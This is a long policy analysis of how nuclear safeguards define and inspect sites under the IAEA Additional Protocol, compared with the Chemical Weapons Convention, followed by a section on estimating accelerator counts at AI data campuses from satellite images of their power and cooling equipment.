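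Each place has an ordinary explanation but might also interest a nuclear inspector. Precision machine tools could help make centrifuge parts, and reprocessing plants need corrosion-resistant vessels.

The cask warehouses are also a rare clue to what "co-located" means. The IAEA lists storage for shielded casks among the services that a site should include when they are co-located, but Ruritania leaves these warehouses off its site. The example implies that 2.4 km is too far to count as co-located, at least for this kind of building, though the IAEA does not make this a rule.

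The IAEA can use Article 2.b.(ii) to check a suspicious omission, but not to redraw a site. A state's reply does not automatically move the boundary. If a change is needed, the state can make it in its next annual site declaration. The article also works only if the IAEA already knows about the place, perhaps from satellite images or an inspector's observations.

The idea was in the secretariat's first draft of the protocol, and its substance survived the negotiations. In the 1996 working draft, the IAEA had to believe that the place might be related to a site's "nuclear activities or associated infrastructure". The final text refers to "the activities of that site". Rosenthal and colleagues describe the changes as editorial, although the final wording makes it especially clear that a link to a site's non-nuclear work could be enough.

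The main dispute was about governments' power over private businesses. After the committee's first meetings in July 1996, Argentina and Egypt proposed making the duty subject to constitutional obligations. The committee did not adopt their language and kept the requirement of "every reasonable effort", which also applies to private nuclear research. During the debate on private research, Mexico objected that the phrase was imprecise and might create loopholes. The chairman replied that it implied a very serious effort.

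Under that compromise, a state must describe a privately owned building on a site, but must only make an effort to describe a similar building outside it. The weaker duty is reasonable for a factory 7.8 km away, which may have no connection with nuclear work and no regulator with authority to question it. But it also gives a reluctant state an incentive to draw the site boundary so that a building just across the road falls outside it.

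### Who draws the line in the European Union

Under the model protocol, the state delimits a site. In the European Union, the current definition describes a site as an area delimited by both Euratom and a member state without nuclear weapons. This definition appears in the regulation attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (Euratom) 2025/492 of 18 February 2025 approving a Commission regulation* (2025).

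Under the EU version of the protocol, *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and others, each state and the Community both provide the information on sites.

The Commission's involvement makes it harder for a government to draw a convenient boundary unnoticed, because the Commission has its own inspectors and design information with which to check the state's proposal. But its involvement does not necessarily produce larger sites, since its 2005 advice favors leaving out buildings that do not contribute to the nuclear mission.

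The Council of the European Union's text keeps the protocol's central ambiguity. A site includes co-located plants that "provide or use essential services", with the same three examples and no definition of "essential". Some other details are more explicit:

- A site can contain one or more installations.
- A reactor or other installation counts as one from the planning stage, so a site could exist before construction begins.
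- Several holders of small amounts of nuclear material, grouped together under criteria agreed with the Commission, may form a single site.

The last provision stretches the ordinary meaning of "site", because a site of this kind could consist of rooms in different towns. It is a practical way to deal with minor users, but it would be a poor model for a place where the surrounding buildings matter.

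In a joint statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2025), the Council and the Commission agreed that the 2005 recommendation would continue to guide operators until the Commission adopted an updated version. The "nuclear mission" test therefore remained as guidance after the regulation for which the Commission wrote it was no longer in force.

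### Real disputes

A brief search, which did not cover the IAEA's reports on Iran, found no public account of the IAEA and a state disagreeing over where a particular site ends under the protocol. This is weak evidence that such disputes are rare. The IAEA acknowledged in 2004 that the area of a site was not obvious in "a few instances", but it did not name them.

*Using a Web Based Geographic Information System* (Rialhe, Niemeyer and Rutkowski, 2017) describes work at Jülich, a German research center, on a way to create and submit digital site maps, since neither the protocol nor the guidelines prescribe a special format. Better maps could make a changed boundary easier to spot, but they would not settle whether a particular building should be inside it.

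Disagreements may also receive little publicity, because the IAEA has to protect confidential information in states' declarations and can resolve questions through unpublished consultations. The dispute over the two structures at Yongbyon became public, but it predates the protocol and was about access, not whether the structures belonged on a declared site.

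## Access inside and outside the boundary

Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can enter any place on a site. For a building just outside the boundary, they normally need a specific question, and the state can offer an alternative to entry. If the protocol had bound North Korea when it turned inspectors away at Yongbyon, the country's duty to admit them would have depended on where the site boundary lay.

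Articles 4 to 7 of the protocol contain these rules on complementary access.

### Any place on a site

Article 5 requires the state to provide access to "any place on a site". A place does not have to be a building, so the right also covers yards, basements and structures that the state left off its map. Under Article 4, the IAEA makes these visits to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities. It can choose where to go without giving evidence of a problem.

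The IAEA must not seek to verify a state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It could not, for example, send inspectors to Ruritania's research center every spring as a routine check of all 26 entries. Inspectors have to be selective, so a vague or misleading building description could lead them to visit the wrong places.

The IAEA normally has to give at least 24 hours' notice. The notice must be in writing and state the reasons for the visit and what the inspectors plan to do. Inspectors who are already on the site, for an ordinary inspection or to verify design information, can ask to see another place there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. For example, an inspector who arrives at Ruritania's power station at 9 a.m. to check spent fuel could ask to see the pump house and be inside by 11.

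Two hours is too short to dismantle a row of centrifuges or clean a laboratory thoroughly, but long enough to switch off a machine or carry away a box of documents. The short notice therefore works best against activities that need heavy equipment or leave physical traces.

Visits take place during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. Government officials can accompany the inspectors as long as the officials do not delay them.

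Article 6 lists what inspectors may do on a site:

- Look around.
- Take environmental samples, for example by wiping surfaces with a cloth that a laboratory then examines for tiny particles of nuclear material.
- Use devices that detect and measure radiation.
- Apply seals and other devices that would reveal tampering.
- Use other objective methods, if the Board of Governors has agreed to them and the IAEA has consulted the state.

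The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' summary *Additional Protocol*, last updated in October 2024, also mentions examining records. Article 6 allows this at uranium mines and declared factories outside a site, but not during complementary access on a site. Inspectors can still see a reactor's accounts during ordinary inspections, but in a site's cafeteria or workshop they rely on what they can see, sample and measure.

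### Managed access

A state can ask for managed access on a site or outside one. Article 7 gives three reasons:

- To keep information that could help others make nuclear weapons from spreading.
- To meet requirements for safety or for the physical protection of nuclear material.
- To protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information.

The model text does not list national security as a separate reason for limiting access. Whatever the reason, the arrangements must still let inspectors obtain credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities, and resolve any question or inconsistency that led to the visit.

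The state can indicate in its declarations where it may want managed access, as Ruritania does for parts of the building where it makes centrifuges. This allows the state and the IAEA to agree on arrangements before inspectors arrive. A state that has not done this can still ask for managed access later.

Unlike Article 7, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention describes particular methods. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the convention's rules for "challenge inspections", which one member state can request in another. The inspected state may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or limit the analysis of samples to a yes-or-no answer about listed chemicals. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

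Another of the convention's methods is random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number or percentage of the buildings to enter. If they could enter five of 26 buildings and had no idea which one was suspicious, they would have about a 19% chance of picking it. A reliable site description would improve their chances by letting them rule out the least likely buildings first.

A state can take these measures only so far, because it must still satisfy the inspectors. Under the convention, a state that keeps something covered must make every reasonable effort to show that the object is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of the cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the entrance. The Additional Protocol has a similar principle but leaves the methods to negotiation.

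### Outside the line

Inspectors have a firm right of access to some places outside a site, including uranium mines and decommissioned nuclear plants. At most other outside places, their rights are weaker and depend on whether the state has declared the place. In the table below, a "declared place" is one the state has reported because of its nuclear research or manufacturing, or has described because the IAEA asked about places that might be functionally related to a site.

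| | Any place on a site | Declared place outside a site | Other place specified by the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities | Resolve a question or inconsistency | Resolve a question or inconsistency |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours, or two hours in conjunction with other work on the site | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Main activities | Observation, environmental samples, radiation measurements, seals | Observation, environmental samples, radiation measurements, production and shipping records | Environmental samples first, then observation and radiation measurements if the question remains |
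| If the state is unable to provide access | No alternative in the text | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at adjacent places or by other means |

When the three buildings that Ruritania sold were inside the research center's boundary, an inspector working at the center could have asked to enter them at two hours' notice. Now that they are outside, the IAEA can ask for access only to resolve a question, must give a day's notice and must start with environmental sampling. If Ruritania cannot provide access, it can suggest sampling from the street instead.

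The IAEA can strengthen its position by first asking Ruritania to describe the buildings under Article 2.b.(ii). Once Ruritania describes them, the buildings become declared places, and inspectors can look around and examine relevant production and shipping records from the start.

The protocol does not define "unable" or say who decides whether a state is unable to provide access. One government might consider a locked gate and an uncooperative owner enough, while another might not. The state must at least act "without delay", and it has to satisfy the IAEA's requirements, which is a stricter test than offering something. For example, a photograph of an empty room might show that a large machine is not there, but it would not show whether the room contains traces of uranium.

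### Why Committee 24 kept the softer duty

The dispute about governments' power over private businesses also affected the rules on access. A nuclear plant needs a license, and the state can make access for inspectors a condition of that license. The owner of an ordinary factory has accepted no such condition, and many constitutions protect private premises from searches.

Rosenthal and colleagues follow the debate in Committee 24, which negotiated the protocol, over the preamble, the duties to provide information and the rights of access. The committee treated access much as it treated information. It included a reminder in the preamble that the IAEA must take the rights of individuals into account, rather than a constitutional exception, and kept the duty of "every reasonable effort" for certain places outside sites.

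The final text suggests why the committee preferred this compromise. A general exception would also have covered nuclear sites, where the IAEA most needed firm access. Each state would have interpreted its own constitution, so the IAEA could not have known which visits it could count on. The softer duty applies only where the legal problem is most likely to arise. It also requires the state to find another way to answer the IAEA's question, while a constitutional exception alone could have let the state refuse and do nothing more.

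The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, requires an inspected state to allow the "greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional obligations on property rights or searches and seizures. The state may also take measures to protect national security. But it may not use these exceptions to hide a violation, and if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means.

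To reconcile access with private rights, US law requires the government to give written notice to the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge of a location before each instance of complementary access, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal reference site. The government must give this notice as soon as possible after hearing from the IAEA. If the owner refuses entry, officials can apply to a court for a warrant. Meeting the international duty to provide access may therefore depend on a domestic judge, who would have to act quickly to meet a 24-hour deadline.

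### A building that is missing from the map

Suppose a satellite image from June 2002 shows a large roof at Ruritania's research center where the site map has no building. The protocol's rules show how the IAEA could pursue this hypothetical discrepancy.

An analyst would first look for older images. Ruritania's original declaration described the site as of 1 October 2001. If the roof was already there in September, the declaration was incomplete. If it first appeared in March 2002, Ruritania might have done nothing wrong, because its annual update would not be due until 15 May 2003.

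Under Article 4.d, the IAEA must give the state an opportunity to clarify a question or inconsistency before requesting access, unless it thinks the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Either way, it cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had that opportunity. This protects the state from an accusation based on a misread photograph, but it also gives a dishonest state a warning.

Ruritania might reply that the building is a new warehouse, or that someone forgot to include it. Either way, it should add the building to its site declaration.

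If the building is on the site, inspectors do not need the inconsistency as a reason to enter. They could visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice during an ordinary inspection. Inside, they would check whether the building looked like a warehouse. Shelving and a loading dock would fit, but thick shielding or an unusually powerful ventilation system would raise new questions. They could also wipe a few surfaces and have the samples analyzed.

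Ruritania might instead reply that the building is outside the site. It would then have to explain where the boundary runs, and the IAEA could compare the answer with the map. If the answer was correct, the IAEA would need to base its request for access on the inconsistency or another question, and would have to start by taking samples. Access would also depend on whether Ruritania was willing to overcome any objections from the owner.

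Under Article 10, the IAEA must tell the state within 60 days of the visit what activities it carried out. It must also report the results on any question or inconsistency within 30 days of establishing them. If the samples and the inspectors' observations supported the warehouse explanation, the case would end with a corrected declaration. If Ruritania refused entry or could not explain traces of uranium, the IAEA could take the matter to the Board of Governors.

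### Three places in Iran

A case in Iran followed a similar path, although it did not concern a site map. The IAEA (2025) reports that in 2019 it identified questions about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities in Iran. It asked Iran to respond under Article 4.d and provided detailed information about the basis for its questions. Inspectors then carried out complementary access at three undeclared places: Turquzabad in 2019, and Varamin and Marivan in 2020. Iran denied them access to the last two for several months before agreeing to the visits.

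Samples from all three places contained man-made uranium particles. The IAEA's Director General told the Board that the agency had sought explanations ever since, including in high-level meetings. He did not find Iran's answers technically credible, and said that Iran had tried to sanitize the places.

The case is good evidence that environmental sampling can reveal past nuclear work despite delays and an attempted cleanup. It also shows that inspectors can get important results under the weaker rules that apply outside a site. But they could not force Iran to explain the particles, and the questions were still open about five years later. A firm right of entry would have helped them reach Varamin and Marivan sooner, but it would not have made Iran explain what they found.

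### How often the IAEA uses complementary access

The IAEA carried out complementary access 183 times in 2018, up from 140 in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. That was about 6% of the agency's 3,011 in-field verifications that year. The 2018 figure is the most recent separate count found.

Newer totals do not separate complementary access from other visits. The IAEA conducted nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 191 states in 2025 and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). If complementary access made up the same share of verifications as in 2018, there would have been about 180 instances in 2025, but this is a rough guess.

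Visits of this kind are rare for most states. *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (Rockwood, 2018) gives 127 as the number of states without nuclear weapons that were implementing a protocol at the end of 2017. That year's 140 instances of access average about 1.1 per state, and countries with large nuclear industries probably received more than their share. By 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force, so the average may since have fallen.

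There appears to be no published study of the visits' combined findings. Confidentiality may be one reason. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) has an appendix on activities under the protocol and a section on difficulties in obtaining access, but the IAEA restricts the report's distribution. Without such a study, it is hard to say how often site visits reveal a wrongly described building, or whether most errors are found in other ways.

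The strongest conclusion the IAEA publishes about a state, the "broader conclusion", is that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the agency must find no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. In 2019, it drew this conclusion for 69 of the 131 states with both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol. For 2024, the figures were 75 of 137, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. These assessments draw on complementary access, satellite images, trade data and ordinary inspections, and the totals do not show how much each one matters.

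Rockwood's survey of 20 states and Euratom about their experience with the protocol gives a better idea of the burden on states. Almost all the states, and Euratom, reported fewer IAEA missions after the protocol came into use, although the numbers varied with their nuclear activities. They also described extra work, particularly in the early years, such as changing laws and training staff. The answers are self-reported and may not represent states that avoided the protocol. Still, they suggest that wider access rights need not lead to more inspections, because an agency that can look anywhere on a site may not need to visit the same reactor as often.

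### Countries with nuclear weapons

The rights described above come from the model text, and countries with nuclear weapons accepted much less. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Chinese and Russian protocols do not give inspectors physical access to any facilities. India's has no provisions for complementary access. The British and French protocols generally follow the model, but apply only to activities linked to countries without nuclear weapons.

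The United States accepted complementary access, but its protocol excludes activities with direct national security significance. The US government also decides when and where to use managed access. The center says the US protocol is meant to help the IAEA develop better methods for use in other countries, rather than to detect secret work in the United States. Even smooth US inspections are therefore a limited test of whether a nuclear power would open a place it wanted to hide.

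### Who settles a disputed line

The IAEA can question the boundary a state draws, but the Additional Protocol gives it no procedure for drawing its own and sets no deadline for reaching agreement.

If consultations failed, the IAEA could report the problem to its Board of Governors. The standard safeguards agreement also allows either side to take most disputes about its interpretation to an arbitral tribunal, and this right should extend to the protocol because the protocol supplements the agreement. A tribunal could in principle decide whether a substation provides an essential service, but it would probably take far too long to help inspectors who wanted to see inside the building that week.

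The IAEA can often avoid arguing over whether a building is part of the site by requesting access to it as a place outside the site. This makes an unresolved boundary less serious, but the state still benefits from the weaker rules for places outside the site until the dispute is resolved.

### The chemical weapons alternative

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a timed procedure for settling a site's boundary during a challenge inspection, set out in Part X of its Verification Annex. Any member state can request a challenge inspection of any facility, declared or undeclared, on another member's territory, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection.

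The state that requests the inspection draws the first line, called the requested perimeter. The line must run at least 10 meters outside any building or other structure, and the same distance outside any security enclosure the state wants to include. It may not cut through an existing security enclosure. If the line breaks these rules, the inspectors redraw it.

The inspected state can accept the requested perimeter or propose an alternative, and the line that finally applies is called the final perimeter. The table shows the deadlines for an undeclared place. Unless otherwise noted, hours are counted from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, such as an airport.

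| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the planned arrival | The OPCW tells the inspected state where the inspection site is |
| 12 hours | The inspected state begins to record vehicles leaving the requested perimeter |
| 24 hours | The inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes an alternative |
| 36 hours | The inspectors reach the final perimeter or, without agreement, the alternative one |
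| 72 hours after the inspectors reach the alternative perimeter | If there is still no agreement, the alternative perimeter becomes final |
| 108 hours | The inspected state provides access within the requested perimeter |

If the two sides cannot agree, the inspected state's alternative perimeter therefore becomes final. That alternative must include the whole of the requested perimeter, so the state can enlarge the area but not shrink it. The state must also provide access within the requested perimeter, whichever line becomes final, so its choice of line cannot exclude a building that the other state suspected.

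A state that wants to limit access has a reason to draw a small site under the Additional Protocol, but it would prefer a large perimeter under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a large perimeter keeps inspectors farther away while negotiations continue. Inspectors can take air, soil, wipe and effluent samples from a band up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter, but those samples will probably be less useful if the perimeter is a kilometer from the suspected building.

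The convention limits this tactic as well. The alternative should normally run close to the surrounding security barrier, if there is one. The inspected state should also meet at least two of three conditions:

- The alternative area is not significantly larger than the requested one.
- The two lines are a short, uniform distance apart.
- At least part of the requested perimeter is visible from the alternative one.

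Parties can argue over these conditions because "significantly" and "short" have no numerical definition. The deadlines matter more because they prevent the argument from going on indefinitely.

The procedure is slower than complementary access. With the minimum notice, inspectors might not get inside until 120 hours, or five days, after the inspected state learns the location. For the first 24 of those hours, nobody has to record what leaves. After that, the inspected state or the inspectors record the traffic, and once the inspectors reach the perimeter they can check departing vehicles, subject to managed access. They may not search departing people or personal passenger vehicles. Someone could therefore still carry out a small component in a pocket, though it would be difficult to remove a truckload of equipment unnoticed at that stage.

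Declaring a perimeter in advance saves much of this time. If the requested perimeter matches or falls within the declared perimeter of a declared facility, the declared line normally becomes final without negotiation. The inspectors must reach it within 24 hours. At most declared facilities, access follows a briefing and discussion of no more than three hours, so inspectors could be inside within 27 hours instead of 108. Once access begins, the inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the inspected state agrees.

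No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 23 years. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calls such a request a venture into "uncharted territory". A later request would probably have attracted wide attention, but none has surfaced. The convention sets out the perimeter procedure precisely, but there is therefore no record of how it works when a government is determined to resist.

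One reason may be that a government has to formally accuse another state, describe its concern and provide the information behind it, which may mean revealing intelligence. Article IX of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* also allows the organization's Executive Council to stop an inspection within 12 hours, by a three-quarters majority, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. The IAEA can request complementary access on its own initiative, and on a site it can do so without alleging that anything is wrong.

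## The buildings of an AI campus and what they reveal

Most of the equipment on an AI campus either supplies electricity to the data halls or removes their heat. Much of it stands outdoors, so analysts can count it in satellite images and estimate how many accelerators the campus could run. They can use such estimates to distinguish a large data hall from a warehouse, but not to determine the exact number of accelerators or what the accelerators are computing.

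### A campus in Texas

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a good example because both its builder and outside analysts have described it. Crusoe (2025), the company that built the campus, announced a plan for eight buildings with about 4 million square feet (370,000 m²) and 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of power. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers, says in its profile *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that all eight were probably operating by November 2026. Oracle owns the accelerators, and OpenAI uses them.

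Epoch AI puts each building's "IT power" at 103 megawatts (MW). This is the capacity available for computing equipment, including servers, storage and network switches, but not for cooling or lighting.

Each building can run about 50,000 accelerators, which would fill roughly 700 racks. A rack takes up about half a square meter, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, so the racks would cover some 350 m² in a building with about 45,500 m² of floor space. Aisles, electrical rooms, cooling pipes and offices take up much of the rest. Floor area, one of the few measurements in a nuclear site declaration, is therefore a poor guide to the number of accelerators.

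The number of buildings is also a poor guide to a campus's computing capacity. Converge Digest reports that Crusoe is planning a campus for Microsoft in Abilene with only two new buildings, each of which could support up to 336 MW of computing equipment. That is more than three times as much as a Stargate building.

The table lists the main structures on a large campus. Its descriptions of what the cooling equipment, backup generators and substations look like come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The other entries are mostly judgments based on how the equipment works.

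| Structure | From above | Can the halls run without it? | Could it house accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Large roof, with cooling units on it or beside it | Not applicable | Yes |
| Substation and switchyard | Gray slab with boxes and cables; in China, often a rectangular building with cables coming out | Only with enough on-site generation | Not in the open air, but an enclosed one could |
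| Gas power plant | Rows of turbines with exhaust stacks | Yes, if the grid connection is large enough | Its control or maintenance building could |
| Batteries | Rows of identical containers | Usually, with less protection from power fluctuations | A similar container could |
| Backup generators | Rows of rectangular units beside a hall | Yes, until the main supply fails | A large enclosure could |
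| Cooling plant | Rectangular units with fans on top | No | A pump or chiller building could |
| Water treatment | Tanks, basins and small buildings | Yes, if the cooling uses little water | Its buildings could |
| Network building | Small, plain building | Work inside one hall could continue | Yes, easily |
| Warehouse | Large, plain roof with loading docks | Yes | Yes, after conversion |
| Repair shop | Plain building, or a room in a hall | Yes, until too many parts fail | Yes, and it would normally hold a few |
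| Office | Ordinary building with a parking lot | Yes | A few racks |

Some of these structures may be part of the same building. For example, a Texas regulatory filing for Abilene's second building covers four data halls and an administrative office. A description that listed only one use per building would omit either the data halls or the office.

### Electricity

A switchyard connects the campus to high-voltage power lines, and a substation reduces the voltage. Abilene has a 200 MW substation, which Epoch AI considered large enough for the first two buildings, and a 1 GW substation for the rest of the campus.

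Large factories also need substations, so a substation does not prove that a site is a data center. Epoch AI notes that at Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI plans another Stargate site, a Foxconn factory already had a substation connected. An existing factory can therefore give a data center both a building and a power supply.

Gas turbines are harder to interpret because they would look the same from above whether they supplied main or backup power. Crusoe described Abilene's turbines as backup, but Cleanview, an energy-data company, suggests they may have provided the main supply at first and would become backup once the grid connection was ready.

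They may also stand some distance from the halls. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a campus in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to SpaceX's AI division. The company put the campus's gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. An analyst who looked only at the Memphis property would miss them. (Whether such a plant belongs inside the campus boundary is a separate question.)

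Permits can also understate the equipment on a site. At the older Colossus 1 campus, the company originally had a permit for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak, according to Cleanview. The company has since removed the temporary turbines, and the remaining 12 provide about 198 MW, in addition to 300 MW from the grid.

Cleanview also counted 119 battery units at Colossus 1, with a combined output of about 120 MW. Batteries can cover a short peak or interruption but do not generate electricity, so adding their output to the other 500 MW would overstate how many accelerators the site could run continuously.

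Most backup generators burn diesel. In the United States, air pollution rules make diesel impractical as the main power source, because a gigawatt of diesel generators could reach an important emissions threshold within a few hours. A government could exempt a secret project from these rules, so an inspector should not assume that diesel generators are only for emergencies.

### Cooling and water

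The halls depend most directly on cooling. A rack of 72 modern accelerators uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI data center. Fans alone cannot remove that much heat from such a small space.

Instead, a liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and carries the heat out of the rack. A heat exchanger passes the heat to a separate water loop, which takes it to equipment outside. There are three common types:

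- Cooling towers, in which some of the water evaporates and cools the rest.
- Air-cooled chillers, which work like large refrigerators and blow the heat into the air.
- Dry coolers, which use fans and outside air without refrigeration.

All three have to release heat into the atmosphere, so operators cannot easily hide them indoors. Amazon's standard data centers are an exception, with no obvious fans outside even though they can house tens of thousands of the company's own accelerators. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power.

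The equipment outside may also change, and it could differ between identical halls in different climates. NVIDIA, the main maker of accelerators, designed its latest racks for cooling liquid as warm as 45°C. In a cool climate, dry coolers could handle most of the heat from these racks, and the chillers would run only on the hottest days. In Arizona, the same racks would also need other cooling equipment for much of the year.

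The need for water treatment depends on the type of cooling. Cooling towers need a constant supply of water to replace what evaporates. Abilene recirculates its water in a closed loop, so it should need much less. Data Center Map's directory entry *xAI Colossus 2* mentions a possible plant to recycle wastewater for cooling. A treatment plant is weak evidence of a campus's size, since a large campus with dry coolers might hardly need one.

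### Accelerators outside the data halls

Warehouses deserve attention because companies have turned ordinary industrial buildings into data centers. SpaceX reports in its 2026 *S-1/A*, a stock-market filing, that it brought the first cluster at Colossus online in 122 days, using the shell of an existing factory. The site of Colossus 2 also included a warehouse.

A network building could be easier to convert, though it would probably hold fewer accelerators. It already has power, cooling and fiber-optic cables for computing equipment, and new racks would not look out of place.

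A single rack, which would fit in almost any room on the campus, could break a strict limit on computing power. Abilene's roughly 400,000 accelerators have the computing performance of about a million H100s, or roughly 2.5 H100s each. One rack of 72 therefore equals about 180 H100s, more than 11 times the limit of 16 in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

A single rack of AI servers would need little outdoor cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimated that the 121 chillers at Colossus 2 could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. A rack there uses about 140 kW, so one chiller could serve about 12 racks. A single rack could therefore share a neighboring hall's cooling without any visible change.

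A hidden cluster of 5,000 accelerators would need about 10.5 MW and six or seven such chillers. An analyst would have a reasonable chance of noticing the chillers beside a building declared as an office, but a much lower chance of detecting the cluster if the operator piped its heat to the cooling plant of a large hall.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several groups of perhaps 5,000 accelerators each could be used together for a large training run. They therefore think monitoring may need to include relatively small data centers.

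### Measuring a campus from above

Epoch AI usually estimates a campus's power from its cooling equipment, in four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling and count the units. Images with a resolution of 30 cm or better can also show the number of fans on each unit.
2. Estimate the capacity of one unit from its fans and floor space. Epoch AI derived the relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
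3. Multiply by the number of units, then divide by a "cooling overhead" to get the IT power. This step is necessary because power supplies and lights produce heat too.
4. Multiply the IT power by the facility's overhead ratio to get its total power.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The method gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW under standard industry conversions.

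Epoch AI also uses permits and company statements to check its results. An air quality permit normally gives the number and size of the backup generators, whose total output often matches the data center's peak power use. But the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup, so a count of generators could understate their capacity. Permits also describe plans, which may change, and some local governments do not publish permits.

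For Abilene, six estimates from different sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

It reports that about 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true figure would therefore usually be between about 71 and 140 MW. Cooling product specifications suggest that errors could reach a factor of two, because a unit's capacity depends on how the operator runs it.

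When Epoch AI compared its cooling model with other evidence, such as the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. This comparison probably makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using some of the same data.

Larger mistakes happen when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI initially mistook the fans at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The fans were actually air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat. Estimates can also differ for a well-studied campus. Epoch AI has published figures of both 946 MW and 1,246 MW for the IT power of Colossus 2.

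Other analysts might find it hard to reproduce the results exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method does not detail how to analyze the images. States that relied on such estimates in an agreement would need a common procedure, or they could reach different answers from the same image.

Images can also help show whether a building is operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a campus in Inner Mongolia, China, that had an estimated 170 MW of IT power in November 2026. Analysts looked for water vapor above the cooling towers, cars outside and colored streaks on the fans. Satellite cameras can record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a streak. The analysts also noticed that one of the campus's three zones had too little cooling for AI work.

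All of this requires knowing where the data centers are. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Data centers below 100 MW are particularly easy to miss, though together they could hold a large number of accelerators.

### From megawatts to accelerators

A simple formula converts a campus's power into an approximate number of accelerators:

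**Accelerators ≈ total facility power ÷ (overhead ratio × power per accelerator)**

The overhead ratio is the facility's total power divided by its IT power, both at peak use. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run very efficient data centers, and 1.4 for most others. It chose 1.4 as the approximate average of two industry estimates, 1.35 and 1.44.

The power per accelerator has to include a share of the power used by the processors, memory and network equipment that support it. Epoch AI estimates that a server uses 1.53 times as much power as its accelerators alone, and that network switches and other computing equipment add another 14%. With an overhead ratio of 1.4, the accelerators use about 41% of a facility's power.

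Abilene and Colossus 2 together have an estimated 1,770 MW of IT power and about 840,000 accelerators, or 2.1 kW per accelerator. With an overhead ratio of 1.4, a facility with 100 MW of total power could run about 34,000 accelerators. Crusoe's announced plan for 1.2 GW and up to 400,000 accelerators supports this figure, since it works out at about 33,000 per 100 MW.

The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. The GB300 is one of the hardware models at Colossus 2, and Vera Rubin is NVIDIA's newer generation.

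| Case | Overhead ratio | Power per accelerator | Accelerators per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.4 | 2.1 kW | 34,000 |
| More efficient facility | 1.2 | 2.1 kW | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 1.4 | 2.3 kW | 31,000 |
| Vera Rubin at its maximum design power | 1.4 | 3.6 kW | 20,000 |
| Vera Rubin with a power cap | 1.4 | 1.6 kW | 45,000 |

The type of accelerator and the way the operator runs it matter more than the efficiency of the building. The two Vera Rubin cases use the same rack of 72 accelerators. NVIDIA lists the rack's maximum design power as 227 kW, a figure used to plan electrical and cooling equipment rather than to predict actual use. In a test on a workload that answered users' requests, NVIDIA cut the power set aside for each rack from 136 to 101 kW without reducing the work done.

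If the 100 MW figure came from satellite images, it could also be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, which would put the central estimate anywhere from 24,000 to 48,000 accelerators. An analyst who starts from IT power can skip the overhead ratio and divide directly by the power per accelerator.

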